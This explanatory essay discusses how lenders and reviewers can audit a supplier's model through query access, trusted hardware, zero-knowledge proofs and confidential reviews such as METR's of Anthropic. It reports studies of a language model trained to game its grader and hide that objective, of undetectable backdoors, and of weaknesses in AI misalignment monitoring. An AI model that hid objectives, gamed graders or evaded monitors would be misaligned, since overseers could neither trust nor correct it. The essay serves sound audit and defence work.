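Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a serious audit needs more than a model's outputs. A reviewer who can only ask questions sees a tiny part of what a model might do. A model with 20 inputs, each with ten possible levels, has 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A reviewer with access to the internals can calculate which changes to an input would change the output most and test the likely failures first. She can also retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that its owner trained it not to show. She can learn from documents which tests the developer has already run and where the results were poor.

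*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it was hiding. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. One team's failure is weak evidence, and because the other three teams had both weights and data, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

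*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives owners some support by treating access to outputs as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a model produces evidence about the actual system, works the same way for every type of model, and lets the auditor choose new cases instead of relying on old records. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. A supplier can add that the model affects applicants only through its outputs, and that every reviewer who holds the code might leak it or use it to build a copy. But the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than this minimum.

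A validator who is allowed to query a logistic regression credit model freely for exact scores can work out its weights, so withholding them protects very little. This is not true of a large language model. With either kind of model, a validator can't obtain the full training data or the developers' test reports through queries, so the lender should bargain hardest for documents, such as the case definition that researchers needed to explain the failure of Epic's sepsis model.

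A reviewer with full access to a model's internals may still miss a deliberate fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier can add a secret trigger that no feasible number of queries will expose. For some types of model, a reviewer could not find the trigger even with access to the weights.

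### Testing inside protected hardware

In some cases the reviewer can run her test without seeing the model, and the supplier can allow it without seeing her data. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that it can conceal the program, its input and its output while giving users assurance that the intended program ran. The lender and its supplier could use one as follows:

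1. They agree on a test program, and each side reads its code.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates a fingerprint of the code, a long number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. The supplier then sends its model and the lender sends its loan records, both encrypted so that only the approved program can read them.
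5. The program scores the loans, releases the agreed results and erases the rest.

Attestation matters because the lender cannot see what happens inside the chip. Without it, a dishonest operator could load a different program that copied the loan records or always reported a pass.

The agreed results must also be limited, because otherwise the lender could work out the weights by testing one borrower at a time. The two sides might allow only error rates for groups of at least 500 borrowers and cap the number of tests. These rates would be enough to compare applicants under 25 with everyone else, but not to investigate an individual complaint.

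OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK government's AI safety institute. The pilot used an old public language model and public test questions in place of secret ones, so it showed that the procedure could work but put nothing valuable at risk. Protected hardware already has a larger role in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, where nearly half of the blocks of transactions come from systems that use trusted computing, according to Allen and colleagues.

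The extra computing costs little. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that protection slowed typical queries to language models on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7%, and slowed the largest models hardly at all. Some of them worked for Phala, a company that sells this kind of computing. For a credit model that scores a month's applications in minutes, even a much larger slowdown would not matter. The lender would spend far more on engineers to write and check the test program, and on lawyers to agree on its results.

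The main weakness is the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of chips made by the largest manufacturers. In 2025 one group did so with equipment that cost less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine. An attacker who obtains the signing key can produce false attestations, and the other side would send its secrets to an unprotected program. Manufacturers can fix many software flaws with updates, but they generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the computer. For this reason, neither the supplier nor the lender should run the test on the other's machine. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a safer host, though both sides would have to trust its staff and the chip's manufacturer.

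### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. It lets the supplier prove a statement about its model, such as "this model is right about at least 90% of these 5,000 loans", without revealing anything else. The procedure consists of commitment, proof and verification.

To commit to a model, the supplier publishes a number that fixes the weights without disclosing them. One method is to choose a secret random number *r* for each weight *w* and publish

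C = gʷ × hʳ

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and the arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime. Because *r* is random, *C* gives no information about *w*. But the supplier cannot later pretend that it chose a different weight, because finding another pair of numbers that gives the same *C* would mean solving a mathematical problem on which much of today's encryption relies.

The proof uses these commitments in place of the weights. Take a credit model with a constant of −3.0, a weight of 0.2 for each thousand euros of debt and a weight of 0.7 for each missed payment. Multiplying by ten to get whole numbers gives −30, 2 and 7, and the supplier publishes commitments C₀, C₁ and C₂. For an applicant with debts of €5,000 and two missed payments, anyone can calculate

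C₀ × C₁⁵ × C₂² = g⁽⁻³⁰ ⁺ ¹⁰ ⁺ ¹⁴⁾ × h⁽ʳ⁰ ⁺ ⁵ʳ¹ ⁺ ²ʳ²⁾

The result is a commitment to the applicant's score, −6, or −0.6 on the original scale. The supplier reveals the score and the combined random number, r₀ + 5r₁ + 2r₂. The lender puts those two numbers into the formula for *C* and checks that the result matches the commitment. It then knows that the score came from the committed weights, but not what the weights are. The lender could work out the weights from the scores of enough different applicants, so for an audit the supplier uses a more elaborate proof that keeps the individual scores hidden and reveals only whether the accuracy is high enough.

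Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Someone can check the answer by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random list of 1,000 numbers, which takes only about three million. If the answer is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications, and proofs for them use related shortcuts.

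The computation needed to produce a proof depends on the model and the claim. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) proved a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 cases. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved that a language model with 13 billion weights had calculated its output correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's speed on a single H100 chip.

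| | Model | Claim | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Decision tree with 1,029 nodes | Accuracy on 5,000 cases | 250 seconds | 287 kilobytes |
| Sun and colleagues | 13 billion weights | One calculation by the model | Under 15 minutes | Under 200 kilobytes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token | One request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, at 110 tokens a second | 18.78 megabytes |

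The newer system uses better methods and faster hardware, so the largest model does not take the longest. A proof of accuracy was already practical in 2020 for a model as small as the lender's.

Proving every answer from a large language model still takes a lot of computation. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead per chip at about 72 times that of ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. If each of the lender's 16,000 monthly refusal letters required 1,024 tokens, the supplier would need about 41 hours on one chip to prove them all. The lender would need about 76 hours to check them, at 17 seconds each.

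FlashProve also needs more work before a supplier should trust it with a secret. Its developers tested it on a model whose weights anyone can download. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the method is sound, but they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Nobody has formally checked the software that produces FlashProve's proofs. A mistake in that software should not cause a lender whose verifier works correctly to accept a false proof, but it might leak the supplier's weights.

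### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a committed model is useful only if the supplier actually uses that model. The supplier could prove the accuracy of version 3.3 and then score the lender's applicants with a cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), looking at the answers does not reliably reveal a substitute, because a substitute can also give good answers. The supplier therefore has to prove that each answer came from the committed model.

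Checking a random sample of answers may be enough. If the supplier used another model for 1% of the 16,000 letters, checking 160 would have about a 20% chance of missing the substitution. Checking 460 would reduce that chance to 1% and take just over two hours. The lender must choose the sample after receiving the letters, so that the supplier cannot use the approved model only for the letters it expects to have to prove. Each new version of the model also needs a new commitment and a new audit, or the lender will be verifying a model that the supplier has replaced.

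A proof also doesn't show that the test data resemble the people the model will judge. Suppose a model is right about 90% of older applicants but only 60% of those under 25, who make up a tenth of the total. Its true accuracy is 87%, but if the test contains no young applicants, the supplier can produce a valid proof of 90%. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a certificate based on fixed test data may not describe how a model behaves on new data. After the supplier has committed to the model, the validator should draw a fresh sample of the lender's own applicants that includes enough people from small groups.

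The inputs can be wrong as well. If a feed puts annual income in the monthly field, the supplier can still prove that the model calculated the score correctly. Trusted hardware has the same limit. Allen and colleagues point out that it can confirm which website data came from, but not that the website was right. The lender still needs its rules on input data and its comparisons of scores with outcomes.

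Someone has to turn a question into a calculation before anyone can prove the answer. This is easy if the question is whether approval rates for two age groups are within five percentage points of each other. Whether the supplier took reasonable care when it chose its training data is hard to express as a calculation, so a person has to read the documents to answer it.

### Reviewers who may look but not tell

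An owner that will not publish its documents can show them to a reviewer and limit what the reviewer makes public. Anthropic has done this with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The company publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of them with access to non-public material.

In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was small, and METR doubted that the survey showed much about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It judged that Anthropic's report did not justify the conclusion,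 which a reader told only that METR agreed would not have known.

In October METR examined whether Anthropic's models might do serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated checks after the event and measures that block an action before it happens. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

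The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The secrecy had hidden more than technical detail, so outsiders had reason to think better of the monitoring than the reviewers did.

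Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's description of its monitoring but not the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and after its comments the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not alter their conclusions. A company that allows such criticism deserves some credit, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish may become more cautious next time.

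METR had much wider access for the work it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low. But it thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public could see less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Other experts cannot examine the same evidence and reach their own conclusions.

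METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lender could ask for the same terms with little burden on its supplier. A validator would read the training records and test reports at the supplier's office, take no copies, and tell the lender her conclusions and which of them depended on documents she could not show. For a model that decides $192 million of loans a month, the lender might pay a second validator to read the same documents and reach a conclusion before the two discussed the model.
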